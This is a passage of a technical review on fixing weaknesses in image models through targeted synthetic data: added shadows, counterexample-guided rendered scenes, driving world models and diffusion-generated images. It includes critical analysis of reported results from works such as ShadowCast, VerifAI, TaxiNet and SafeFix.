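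*Random Shadows and Highlights* (2021) uses a trapezoid that spans the width of the image to imitate the shadows of buildings and the light from windows and doors. The program picks separate heights for the trapezoid's left and right edges, each between 40% and 80% of the image height. It multiplies the brightness inside the trapezoid by a random factor between 0 and 1, and the brightness outside by a factor between 1 and 2. The brightening outside imitates a camera that handles strong contrast poorly. This complicates a shadow repair because the model then trains on overexposed images as well as shadowed ones.

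The shadows in SynShadow have more natural shapes. Inoue and Yamasaki placed a lamp, a flat surface, a camera and one or two objects in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The objects were human figures or things common outdoors, from 26 categories. Blender calculated how much light reached each point of the surface, and this map became the mask. A larger lamp gives a wider penumbra, so the researchers varied the lamp's radius. They made 10,000 masks and combined them with about 1,800 shadow-free photographs, which allows some 18 million combinations even without varying the shadows' darkness.

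In SynShadow, the object casting the shadow is always outside the picture. This suits a traffic sign shaded by a tree behind the camera, but the method can't produce shadows from objects visible in the picture. It also assumes a flat surface and a single main light. If a wall stands ten metres behind the sign, a real shadow would break at the sign's edge and continue elsewhere on the wall, but the synthetic one runs straight across both. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by darkening only the part of the shadow shape that overlaps the sign.

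Any of these masks can be used for a targeted repair if the program checks where the shadow lands. Suppose the model has a confirmed weakness on signs with 20% to 80% of their area in shadow. The program can use the sign's outline to compute how much of the sign is in shadow, and try new masks until the share falls within that range. Without this check, many of the images will show a sign that is fully lit or fully in shadow.

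Another approach is to copy an object together with its real shadow. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance Shadow Detection with A Single-Stage Detector*, did this to train a network that matches shadows to the objects that cast them. Annotators had outlined 4,293 such pairs in 1,100 images. The program picks a pair and pastes a copy, shifted by up to two-thirds of the object's width horizontally and two-thirds of its height vertically. The copy goes behind the existing objects but on top of their shadows and the background.

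The program doesn't paste the pixels of the old shadow, which would bring the old ground with them. It darkens the new ground by the ratio of two averages:

*R* = mean(*S*) / mean(*T*) × *T*

Here *S* is the color of the original shadow, *T* is the color of the ground at the new position, and *R* is the result. If the old shadow has an average brightness of 60 and the new ground 150, the factor is 0.4. The formula works well when the old and new shadows fall on the same material. If the old shadow fell on asphalt and the new one falls on pale concrete, the formula makes the concrete as dark as shaded asphalt, which is too dark.

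Copying an object with its shadow gives the shadow a visible source and a real shape, but it requires outlines of both, which few datasets have. The pasted object also needs a label added to the existing ones. Copying a sign with its shadow on the pavement doesn't help a model that fails on signs in shadow, because the copied sign casts the shadow rather than lying in it.

### How ShadowCast works

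ShadowCast uses the training data to determine which objects cast shadows and in which direction. Yoon and colleagues designed it for segmenting aerial and satellite images, where the label map already marks buildings and trees. The program needs no trained network, shadow annotations or record of the sun's position.

1. It draws a random number and leaves the image unchanged half of the time.
2. It builds a mask *M* of all pixels whose label is a tall category, such as building or tree. If there are none, it returns the original image.
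3. It makes a greyscale copy of the image to measure brightness.
4. It shifts *M* by 8 pixels in each of eight directions, 45° apart, and removes the pixels that belong to *M* itself. This leaves a probe region next to the tall objects for each direction.
5. It ignores any direction whose probe region has 50 pixels or fewer. If none is left, it returns the original image.
6. It computes the average brightness of each remaining region and chooses the darkest, on the assumption that the real shadows lie there.
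7. It turns the chosen direction by a random angle of up to 15° either way, a step known as jitter.
8. It draws a distance between 5 and 30 pixels, shifts *M* by that distance in the new direction, and again removes the pixels of *M*. What remains is the shadow mask.
9. It draws an attenuation factor between 0.5 and 0.8 and multiplies the RGB values inside the shadow mask by it.

For example, take a square building 40 pixels wide on ground with a brightness of 130, whose real shadow extends 15 pixels to the left with a brightness of 70. Shifting the mask 8 pixels to the left leaves a strip of 8 × 40 = 320 pixels outside the building, all in the real shadow, so left is the darkest direction. Suppose the jitter turns this direction upward by 10° and the program randomly picks a distance of 20 pixels. After rounding, the mask moves 20 pixels left and 3 up. It overlaps the building on 20 × 37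 = 740 pixels, and its other 860 pixels become the new shadow. With an attenuation factor of 0.6, the brightness of lit ground inside the new shadow drops from 130 to 78.

The calculation takes about 17 milliseconds for a 512 × 512 pixel image on an ordinary processor. The program can therefore run during training and give an image a different shadow each time the model processes it.

Because step 8 removes *M*, ShadowCast doesn't darken the tall objects themselves, so it never puts a building in the shadow of a taller one or a tree in the shade of a house. If the confirmed weakness were "trees in the shadow of buildings", ShadowCast would produce no examples of it. Nor would it shade traffic signs in a street scene if the developer listed them among the tall objects. Shifting an outline sideways imitates a shadow only when the camera looks down from above, so the method doesn't carry over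 directly to photographs taken from a car.

The shadows are crude even in aerial images. Every object in an image gets the same shift, so a garden shed casts as long a shadow as a tower. The program also draws each shadow as a single shifted copy of the object's outline, whereas a real shadow covers all the ground between the building and the shadow's far end. A building 10 pixels wide with a shift of 25 pixels therefore gets a dark patch separated from it by a lit gap. Yoon and colleagues also point out that slopes lengthen, shorten or bend real shadows, and that hills cast shadows of their own. They tested the method only on fairly flat ground.

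### Where added shadows go wrong

When two objects block the same sun, the area where their shadows overlap is only slightly darker than either shadow, because the first object has already removed the direct light. A program that adds shadows by multiplying pixel values darkens an existing shadow a second time. ShadowCast is especially prone to this because it looks for the side where the real shadow lies and puts the new one there. In the example above, the brightness of the ground in the real shadow drops from 70 to 42, while the newly shaded ground beyond it has a brightness of 78, so the shadow has two tones that a single sun would not produce. SynShadow avoids the problem by starting from shadow-free photographs. A developer without such a collection could run a shadow detector first and leave the pixels it marks unchanged, although the detector's errors would carry over.

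An added shadow can also point the wrong way, as Yoon and colleagues show with SDAA, a method for cloud shadows in satellite images. The original version takes the sun's position from the image's records and removes existing shadows before adding new ones. Yoon and colleagues had neither sun positions nor shadow annotations in their datasets, so they adapted SDAA to shift the outlines of buildings and trees in a random direction. In one image, the real shadows extend to the left, but the adapted version cast new ones to the upper right, onto the sunlit side of the buildings.

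ShadowCast's brightness test reduces such conflicts but doesn't eliminate them. Asphalt or water beside a building can be darker than the real shadow on the other side. In an area already in shade, all eight directions look alike, and small differences in texture determine the result. Between closely spaced tower blocks, the shadow of one block can darken the sunny side of the next. Averaging doesn't correct this error because the same layout repeats across the image.

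Yoon and colleagues tried a stricter version that added a shadow only when the evidence for a direction was clear. The darkest side had to be darker than the opposite side by at least 10% of the average brightness, and darker than every other side except its two neighbors by at least 3%. They dropped this check because it led to less accurate models, perhaps by leaving more images without an added shadow. Adding shadows in random directions still produced better models than adding none, so an occasional wrong direction probably does limited harm in aerial images.

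Added shadows can also fall where nothing could have cast them. On the same aerial image, RandomShadow's polygons cut straight across a rooftop, a sunlit road, vehicles and trees. SynShadow's mask had a realistic soft edge but covered part of the roof, and the image shows no taller object on the sunny side that could have shaded it. This matters less in street photographs, where the object casting a shadow is often out of view. The more obvious mistakes there are shadows on the sky or on a glowing traffic light, whose lamp is just as bright in the shade. A developer can exclude such areas with a label map. Another option is to relight the whole photograph with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

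The most harmful error is a shadow so dark that the label can't be recovered from the image. Multiplying brightness by 0.1 turns two neighboring surfaces at 180 and 150 into 18 and 15, which a person could barely tell apart. At a factor of 0.01, both round to the same value, and no later processing can restore the difference. *Random Shadows and Highlights* allows factors down to 0, and its trapezoid can cover most of the image. Its highlights can erase detail too, since a factor of 1.7 or more brings both surfaces to the maximum of 255. SynShadow's darkest setting is milder but still shrinks the difference between the two surfaces from 30 to 4.

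If a shadow hides everything on the sign but the image keeps the label "stop sign", the loss still rewards the model for giving that answer. The model can then rely only on the surroundings, such as a pole at a junction, which is the kind of shortcut a repair should avoid. Setting a lower limit on the attenuation factor prevents most of these cases. The limit should depend on the photograph, because a factor that leaves a bright sign readable can hide a dim one. A person should therefore check a sample of the darkest results and discard those in which the sign is no longer identifiable.

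## Rendering new scenes from the model's own errors

Editing a photograph changes the light but leaves every object in the same place. To show a sign at a new distance, under a lower sun or against another background, the developer needs a program that renders the whole scene. The developer can then search automatically for scenes that the model gets wrong and train the model on them.

### From parameters to a labelled image

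The program takes a list of parameters, such as the sign's position, the sun's angle and the choice of background, and produces an image. It can be a compositor, which pastes cut-out objects onto background photographs, or a simulator, such as a game engine, which calculates the image from three-dimensional models of the objects and lights.

The program can label each image automatically because it placed the objects itself. Suppose the simulated camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a sign 0.75 metres wide stands 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. The sign is 1,000 × 0.75 / 15 = 50 pixels wide, and its centre is 1,000 × 3 / 15 = 200 pixels to the right of the middle of the image. The same calculations in the vertical direction complete the bounding box.

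The developer can also change one parameter, such as the sun's height, and keep the rest. A 5-metre tree casts a 5-metre shadow when the sun is 45° above the horizon and an 8.7-metre shadow at 30°. A simulator avoids several faults of pasted shadows. All its shadows match the same sun position, they break where a surface ends, and overlapping shadows don't block the same sunlight twice.

Testing every combination soon requires many scenes, since six factors with two settings each give 64. Sarkar's *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* uses a fractional factorial design, a balanced subset of the combinations. A tester can estimate each factor's effect from 16 of the 64 scenes, provided the factors don't interact much.

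### Counterexample-guided augmentation

Dreossi and colleagues published an early version of the full loop in 2018. Their flat composites and small detector, SqueezeDet, are now outdated, but newer systems still follow the same steps. Their compositor had 35 road backgrounds and 36 car models. Fourteen parameters set the road, the number of cars (one to three), their models and positions, and the picture's brightness, contrast, sharpness and color. For each road, a user marked where cars could stand and how large they should look at the near and far ends.

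1. The program samples a set of parameters.
2. It renders the scene and computes the bounding boxes.
3. It runs the detector on the image. The image counts as an error if precision or recall falls below 0.75.
4. It keeps the errors, called counterexamples, and records their parameters in an error table.
5. It can use patterns in the table to choose parameters that are likely to produce more errors.
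6. The developer adds the counterexamples to the training set and retrains the detector.
7. The search starts again, now against the repaired model.

The original model, trained on 1,500 composites, had precision and recall of about 98% on 750 others, but the researchers still found thousands of composites that it got wrong. For each sampling method, they collected 1,500 counterexamples, trained on half and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they applied ordinary augmentation (crops, flips and blur) to half of the original images.

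The table gives results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four sampling methods, averaged over five experiments.

| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With 750 counterexamples, random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With 750 counterexamples, random but kept apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
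| With 750 counterexamples, Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With 750 counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

A Halton sequence spreads samples more evenly over the parameter space than random draws. Cross-entropy sampling moves toward parameters that have already produced errors. It finds many similar failures, which may explain its lower recall here.

The first row looks bad partly because the researchers chose the test images from the original model's errors, so some improvement would follow from retraining alone. The gap between ordinary augmentation and the counterexamples is more informative, but it has two possible causes. The counterexamples were images the model had gotten wrong, and they were also new scenes, whereas ordinary augmentation only altered old ones. Adding 750 new composites without checking for errors would have separated these causes, but the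 researchers didn't report such a test.

The researchers ran the loop three times. In the first round, they added counterexamples equal to 17% of the original training set, which raised precision on held-out counterexamples from 69.6% to 82.0%. A new search then found images on which the repaired model's precision was 59.2%. The second round raised precision on those images to 82.2%, but another search found a further set on which it was 53.1%. The third round raised that figure to 87.9%, while precision on the first set fell from 86.5% to 83.8%. On the ordinary test set, precision stayed between 98.3% and 99.7% throughout.

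The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the growing search time as an informal sign that the model is becoming more reliable. This inference holds at most for scenes their compositor can produce.

### What an error table can show

Each row of the error table describes one counterexample. The columns hold the sampled parameters and descriptive features such as the car's color or the type of road. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, list three ways to get training images from the table:

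- pick rows at random, which keeps the variety of the errors;
- pick the *k* most similar rows, which gives many variants of one failure; or
- generate new scenes with the help of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the recorded parameters vary most.

The 2018 work measures similarity by counting the differences in backgrounds and car models, then adding the ordinary distance between the numerical parameters. Moving one car gave a distance of 0.48 in one example, while changing the background and a car model gave 2.

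One search in the 2018 experiments combined PCA with a count of the most frequent cars and backgrounds. It found 329 errors in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for the Halton sequence. Training on 250 images from this search gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on the mixed test set. These results nearly match those from random sampling while using a third as many added images.

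The table is less reliable as an explanation. In one analysis of 500 counterexamples, PCA gave large weights to a car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44). Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these parameters, although they write in describing the method that a large weight marks a parameter that makes no difference. Their description makes more sense than their conclusion, because if a model fails only in dark images, its errors all have a similar brightness, and brightness gets a small weight even though darkness is the cause.

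In the same analysis, 13 of the 500 errors involved a white car driving away on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera. A developer can't tell whether this combination is a weakness without knowing how often the model handled it correctly, so an error table should record successes too.

### VerifAI, Scenic and a shadow on a runway

The 2019 paper's toolkit, VerifAI, connected this procedure to full simulators and tested whole systems. In one example, it varied the position and color of a broken-down car behind traffic cones. The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car was orange, so the simulated vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed.

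*Scenic* (2018) added a programming language for describing the scenes. A short program can place one car 4 to 10 metres behind another and slightly to one side, and the software then generates random scenes that fit. In one experiment, the researchers replaced 250 of 5,000 training images from a video game with images of overlapping cars. Precision on such images rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, averaged over eight runs, and performance on the ordinary test images didn't change. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, still uses the language, generating Scenic programs automatically from lists of manoeuvres and positions.

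In the same work, a detector mistook one car for three, and the researchers rendered variants of the scene to find out why. The car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all mattered. Replacing a tenth of the training set with varied images of close cars raised precision on the general test set from 82.9% to 87.4% but lowered recall from 92.7% to 91.6%. Altered copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7%, probably because they were too alike.

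In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used both tools to diagnose a shadow problem. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position from a camera on its wing, and a controller uses the estimate to steer the plane along the runway's centre line. The researchers varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position in the flight simulator X-Plane. The plane reached the line and stayed within 1.5 metres of it in only 55% of about 4,000 runs.

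The researchers recorded every run in a table, so they could plot TaxiNet's performance against each parameter. TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. In a controlled test of whether the shadow was the cause, they repeated the clear-weather runs with the simulator's shadows switched off and the sun and everything else unchanged. The irregular afternoon performance disappeared.

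They trained a new network on the same number of images, drawn from a wide range of times, weather and positions. It met the requirement in 82% of runs, and its performance no longer depended on the time of day. This broad coverage fixed the shadow problem without a special set of shadow images.

### Does choosing images by error help?

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) includes the comparison missing from the 2018 experiments. Its system, MetaOD, pastes an extra object into a photograph without covering any existing object. The detector should still find everything it found before, so MetaOD counts any change in those results as an error and needs no labels.

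Wang trained a detector on 900 driving photographs and then continued its training in three separate runs. The first used only the original photographs. The second added 900 composites that had caused errors, and the third added 900 composites that nobody had checked for errors. All three runs had the same number of training steps.

Fremont and colleagues made a similar comparison with their retrained TaxiNet, which met the requirement in 82% of runs. They trained it further with 20% more images of three different kinds.

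| Experiment | Images added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOD | None | mAP 9.3 |
| MetaOD | Composites that caused errors | mAP 10.5 |
| MetaOD | Unchecked composites | mAP 8.6 |
| TaxiNet | Varied general scenes | 85% of runs |
| TaxiNet | Scenes sampled where failures were common | 82% of runs |
| TaxiNet | Scenes at a runway intersection, a known weakness | 73% of runs |

Choosing by error helped in MetaOD and hurt in TaxiNet. MetaOD's advantage is uncertain because Wang tested on only 100 photographs, and all three scores are very low. Wang also reused the original photograph's labels, which have no box for the pasted object, so a composite with an extra car trains the detector to treat that car as background. This may be why the unchecked composites made the detector worse.

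TaxiNet's poor result at the intersection also has a plausible explanation. The runway markings are hidden there, so the images contain little that any network could use to estimate its position. As with a sign in complete darkness, the scene has a correct label, but the model can't learn to infer it from the image. Training on many similar scenes may also worsen the network's performance on other scenes.

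Another TaxiNet experiment supports this second explanation. The researchers increased the share of training images from the stretch around the intersection from a fifth to half, included more from the start of the runway, and trained a network from scratch. It met the requirement in 86% of runs, slightly more than the networks trained on general scenes, but did worse than them on the rest of the runway. A developer should therefore compare scenes selected from the model's errors with an equal number of varied new scenes, and keep plenty of ordinary scenes in the training set.

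### Changing the 3D models instead of the scenes

Sometimes the simulated objects themselves cause the confusion. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in rendered infrared images of military vehicles. Their real training photographs showed the vehicles from the front and back, while the test photographs showed them from the side. Adding 9,000 rendered images, which included side views, raised mAP50 (mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5) from 90.0% to 94.6%.

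The repaired model still confused some vehicles. To find out why, the researchers made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer. They made each map by hiding random parts of the image 1,000 times and measuring how the model's score changed. They then compared the maps for correct and incorrect answers, found two faults, and changed the 3D models by hand.

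- The detector mistook a civilian SUV for an armoured carrier because it focused on the SUV's hot bonnet. The researchers made the rendered SUV less shiny, and so more realistic, which drew the detector's attention to its side and rear. These mistakes fell from 57 to 24, and mAP50 rose to 95.7%.
- The detector mistook an anti-aircraft vehicle for the same carrier because both have a bright, hot area at the back. The researchers made the rendered engine much darker than a real one. This less realistic version also scored 95.7%.

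Both changes together gave 96.1%. But with the largest of three detectors, the combination scored 90.7%, less than the 91.6% from the SUV change alone. The scores are averages over four training runs and were measured on real photographs, which is stronger evidence than a test on more rendered images. But the researchers say they computed the saliency maps on test images, so they probably measured the gains on the same images they used to choose the changes.

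This suggests that the most realistic shadows don't always make the best training images. If the saliency maps show that the model relies on a shadow's edge or tint, a developer might vary that feature beyond its natural range.

### Driving world models

Recent work often replaces the hand-built simulator with a driving world model, a generative network that produces realistic video from a starting image, the road layout and the positions of the vehicles. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to repair a detector over three rounds. Each round starts by selecting the 75 validation scenes with the lowest scores and the object categories that the detector detects worst in each scene. A language model then edits similar scenes from the training set by adding objects or changing the weather, and the world model turns the edited images into labelled video.

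The detector's mAP was 39.82 with real data alone. Regenerating nearly the whole training set without targeting raised it to 41.89. Targeted generation raised it to 44.17 after one round and 45.98 after three, using about half as many generated frames as the untargeted version.

These figures don't prove that targeting caused the gain. Yao and colleagues choose their targets and measure their results on the same validation scenes. The untargeted version also adds no new objects, so adding bicycles and motorcycles to random scenes might have helped too. The researchers ran the system with random targets, but they report only how it edited the scenes, not how well the detector then performed.

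Labels also become less certain when a network draws the objects. When the language model planned all its edits in advance, it attempted 1,248 insertions, and the system accepted 117 that left the target area unchanged. Each would have added a box with no new object in it. After drawing an object, the full system checks that pixels have changed and fits the box to the object.

Longer training can also make generated data look more useful than it is. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier projects often trained first on generated data and then on real data, which doubled the training. When the baseline trained on real data for just as long, the generated data offered a negligible advantage. The paper's own method still improved detection under equal training, with less than 2% generated samples.

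Developers are also applying the loop to networks that drive the car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the driving network in constructed scenarios after each round of training and uses the results to update "failure maps". These maps guide the next round of data, much as the error table did in 2018.

### Where rendered scenes fall short

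Rendered images differ from photographs in texture, light and camera noise, so a model trained on them may not work as well on photographs. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) measures this gap with two detectors, DETR3D and PETR. The researchers built a digital copy of a real region, generated realistic images from it, and tested the detectors on the real region.

| Training images | DETR3D, mAP | PETR, mAP |
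|---|---|---|
| Real, from the test region | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Real, from other regions | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Generated only | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real from other regions, plus generated | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Models trained only on generated images scored 3 to 6 points lower than models trained on real images of the same place. Models trained on generated images plus real images from elsewhere did slightly better than those trained on real images of the test region, so combining generated and real images is normally the better choice.

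A search for errors can make the gap worse, because it also collects failures caused by flaws in the renderer. Suppose that, out of 10,000 rendered scenes, the model fails on 200 because the sign is in shadow and on 400 because the simulator draws the sign with a jagged edge. Two-thirds of the counterexamples then come from a flaw that no real sign has. Training on them would improve the score on rendered images, even if the model still failed on real signs in shadow. All the training and test images in the 2018 experiments came from the same compositor, so part of those gains could be limited to that compositor's images. To detect the problem, the developer can rebuild a few of the failed scenes and photograph them, as the 3DB researchers did. The developer should always test the repaired model on real photographs.

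A simulator also can't reveal a weakness to something it doesn't simulate. The 2018 compositor had a setting for the brightness of the whole picture but none for the sun, so no search of its parameters could have isolated a cast shadow as the cause of an error. Even a parameter that exists may have no effect at some settings. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the setting reached about 25%, so a test set to light rain would have shown dry weather. Mital and colleagues used only night-time images because sunlight and reflections were too hard to render, so their results provide no evidence about shadows.

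*Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) describes the same limit for rendering in general and adds that the gains shrink when a model already handles the real task well. It also reports that generative models adapted to the subject produce more plausible images than renderers but can introduce label errors.

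## Making and filtering training images with generative models

Unlike a simulator, a generative model trained on millions of captioned photographs can produce an image of a stop sign in a car park or a village street without anyone modelling either place. But the developer can no longer be sure what each image contains, because the model may leave out the shadow or even the sign.

### How a diffusion model turns text into an image

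The repairs in this section use diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many small steps. Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, describe the procedure. During training, a program mixes random noise into a photograph:

noisy image = √*a* × photograph + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The number *a* is close to 1 for a slightly noisy image and close to 0 for one that is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and learns to output the noise. Suppose *a* is 0.64, a pixel has a value of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise at that pixel is −1. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the network correctly outputs −1, the program can recover the original value: (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

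A text-to-image model also receives the photograph's caption during training, so it learns which shapes and colors go with which words. To make a new image, the program works in the opposite direction:

1. It fills a grid with random noise.
2. The network estimates the noise in the grid, given the prompt (the written description of the wanted image).
3. The program removes a small part of the estimated noise.
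4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often 30 to 50 times, until a clean image remains.

In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the grid holds a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands it into the full picture at the end. Many systems also estimate the noise twice in each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference. The images then match the prompt more closely but vary less.

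### Starting from text, outlines or a whole photograph

To generate images from text alone, the developer writes a prompt such as "a stop sign half in the shadow of a tree" and takes the label from the prompt. This is enough to train a classifier, but a detector also needs the sign's location, which isn't known in advance. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, had to use a separate segmentation network to outline the objects in their generated images.

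ControlNet, an add-on network for diffusion models, lets the developer start from a real photograph. An edge detector turns the photograph into a map of its outlines, and ControlNet uses the map to steer every denoising step so that the new image has the same outlines. The prompt controls what the map doesn't specify, mainly color and texture. Given the outline of a black leather purse and the prompt "a pink fabric purse", the generator can draw a pink purse of the same shape in the same place. The original bounding box should still fit, so DA-CDM, a method for training object detectors, reuses it.

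Relighting gives the generator the whole photograph and a description of the new light. The generator should change the lighting without altering the objects, their materials or their positions.

| Method | Kept from the photograph | Labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing | Category from the prompt, boxes drawn afterwards | The object or the condition is missing |
| Outlines and text | Shapes and positions | Old boxes should fit | Colors and textures change unintentionally |
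| Relighting | Ideally everything except the light | Old boxes and label maps should fit | The network alters details such as lettering |

In the outline method, the edge map of a fully lit sign contains no shadow border, so it doesn't direct the generator to draw one across the sign. A developer could add the outline of a shadow mask to the map, but the outline alone doesn't show which side should be dark. Relighting suits shadows better in principle, because it can produce soft borders and bluish shadows without a formula. But none of the experiments in this section tests it, and a formula with a mask gives more control over where the shadow falls.

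### Early repairs from text alone

Wiles and colleagues followed their 2022 search for weaknesses with a small repair experiment. They had a captioning model describe 7,500 photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of images chosen because classifiers often mislabel them. They generated up to 1,000 images per description and kept the 9,536 that a vision transformer (ViT, a network that processes an image as a set of patches) got wrong. They trained the network again with four-fifths of these, which made up 5% of each batch of training images, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

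Accuracy on the generated test images rose from 5.60% to 88.11%, while accuracy on real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, fell from 82.57% to 82.11%. The test images came from the same generator as the training images, as in the 2018 experiments with composites, so the gain may not carry over to photographs. A test on the ImageNet-A photographs would have been more informative because the descriptions came from them, but Wiles and colleagues report only these two results.

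As with rendered scenes, keeping only the images that a classifier gets wrong also collects the generator's mistakes, including images with wrong labels. One prompt for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon produced a lemon but no salt shaker, and training on such an image teaches the classifier to call a lemon a salt shaker. Wiles and colleagues found that 1.45% of a sample of 2,000 images showed an object from the wrong family of categories. If 145 of 10,000 generated images show the wrong object and the classifier fails on 1% of the rest, the developer collects about 99 real failures and up to 145 images with a wrong label.

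Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, tested their repair on real photographs. Their method has four steps:

1. ChatGPT lists unusual backgrounds for each category, such as a desert for a sea lion.
2. CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, picks the background that best fits each photograph the classifier got wrong.
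3. Stable Diffusion generates images of the category in front of the backgrounds that come up most often.
4. The classifier's last layer is retrained on real and generated images together, while the other layers stay fixed.

Chegini and Feizi collected a classifier's errors on 30,000 photographs, used half of them to choose backgrounds for the generated images, and held back the other half for testing. Accuracy on the held-out errors was therefore 0% before the repair. For six versions of ResNet, a common type of classifier, it rose to between 21% and 28%. In a control where the prompts named only the category, it rose to between 9% and 12%. The backgrounds therefore mattered, but retraining on new images generated without specified backgrounds also corrected some errors. They attribute more than 21% of the errors to backgrounds, but subtracting the control's gains leaves 10 to 19 percentage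 points.

A test set made only of the original model's errors can't show whether the repair caused new ones. On 20,000 other photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.31% to 76.71%, a net gain of 80 images. The original model got about 4,740 of these photographs wrong. If the repair corrected 27% of those errors, as it did in the held-out set, it fixed nearly 1,300 and must have introduced about 1,200 new ones. This is an estimate from the published percentages, not a count by Chegini and Feizi. The same calculation gives about 460 new errors for the control.

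### SafeFix: slice, edit, filter, retrain

The slice-finding system HiBug also included a repair method that generated images from text alone. It inserted the attributes of a failing slice into a sentence, such as "a photo of a pink purse with fabric texture", and gave the sentence to a diffusion model. Xu and colleagues object that such images may differ from the training photographs in many unintended ways. Their method, SafeFix, starts from real photographs instead.

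1. **Slice.** The program finds attribute values that are rare and have low accuracy. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to decide whether a person wears lipstick. For one classifier, the selected values were red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. Only 3.1% of the training portraits showed red hair.
2. **Edit.** The program takes a training photograph without these attributes, extracts its outlines and has ControlNet and Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a new image with them. A smiling, black-haired person without lipstick becomes a sad, red-haired person, and the label stays "no lipstick".
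3. **Filter.** A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, answers a yes-or-no question about each new attribute and about the label. The program keeps the image only if every attribute is present and the label still holds.
4. **Retrain.** The developer trains the classifier on the original photographs and the accepted images.

Generating 1,000 images takes about an hour on one A100 graphics processor, and filtering them takes another ten minutes. The filter accepts 70% to 80% of the images. It is needed to reject images that don't match their prompts, such as those where the prompt asked for red hair but the generator made the background reddish instead. In another case, a black leather barber's chair became pink but still looked like leather.

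The edit preserves less of the photograph than the word "edit" suggests, because an edge map contains no colors and the generator has to invent those of the clothes and the background. The prompt includes an instruction not to change other colors, but the edge map doesn't show what they were. The missing colors matter for lipstick, which is recognized largely by its color. Xu and colleagues report that over 98% of the images kept the correct label, which is surprisingly high for a prompt that doesn't mention lipstick.

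### Results on CelebA and ImageNet10

Xu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a ViT and a network with CLIP's design. They used CelebA, with 80,000 training and 20,000 validation portraits, and ImageNet10, with 10,400 training and 2,600 validation photographs of ten kinds of everyday objects, such as purses and coffee mugs. The table gives validation accuracy after adding 1,000 images to CelebA or 100 to ImageNet10.

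| Data and network | No images added | HiBug, text only | SafeFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 90.68% | 90.93% | 91.69% |
| CelebA, ViT | 85.07% | 87.60% | 87.65% |
| CelebA, CLIP | 89.85% | 90.03% | 90.72% |
| ImageNet10, ResNet-18 | 71.81% | 73.27% | 74.08% |
| ImageNet10, ViT | 97.46% | 97.45% | 98.01% |
| ImageNet10, CLIP | 93.73% | 93.35% | 94.25% |

SafeFix has the highest score in each row, although its lead over HiBug for the ViT on CelebA is ten portraits. Adding 10,000 images instead of 1,000 helped little. On CelebA, the ResNet reached 91.71%, while the ViT dropped to 87.08%, below the 87.88% of Mask-ControlNet, which does not target a particular weakness.

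Xu and colleagues state that all three networks started from random weights, but a ViT trained from scratch on 10,400 photographs would not normally reach 97%. That score is more typical of a network pretrained on a much larger collection. If that collection was ImageNet, the network had probably already seen the validation photographs.

### Did the gains come from the failing slices?

Xu and colleagues argue that SafeFix repairs the chosen slices rather than improving the classifier in general. When they added images of pink and fabric objects to the ImageNet10 training data, accuracy on fabric objects rose from 65.85% to 75.61%, while accuracy on photographs with rocks in the background did not change.

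These percentages are based on few images. Both are multiples of 1/41, and a rare slice must contain less than 5% of the 2,600 validation photographs, so the fabric slice has 41, 82 or 123 images. The repair therefore changed the net number of correct answers by 4, 8 or 12. These counts are calculated from the published percentages, as is the earlier figure of five images gained on pink objects. Over the whole validation set, the ResNet got about 59 more photographs right. At most 17 of these showed pink or fabric objects, so at least 42 came from outside the targeted slices.

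The pattern on CelebA is similar. After 10,000 added images, the ResNet got 206 more portraits right, but only 8 more of the 621 with red hair. The choice of slice made little difference to overall accuracy. Adding 1,000 images of only sad faces gave 91.68%, compared with 91.69% for all three attributes together. A general benefit from extra training data would explain these results at least as well as a targeted repair.

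Xu and colleagues also counted failing slices before and after training.

| Images added | Failing slices before | Failing slices after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA: red hair, brown skin and sad expression | 10 | 4 |
| CelebA: sad expression only | 10 | 7 |
| ImageNet10: pink and fabric | 13 | 7 |
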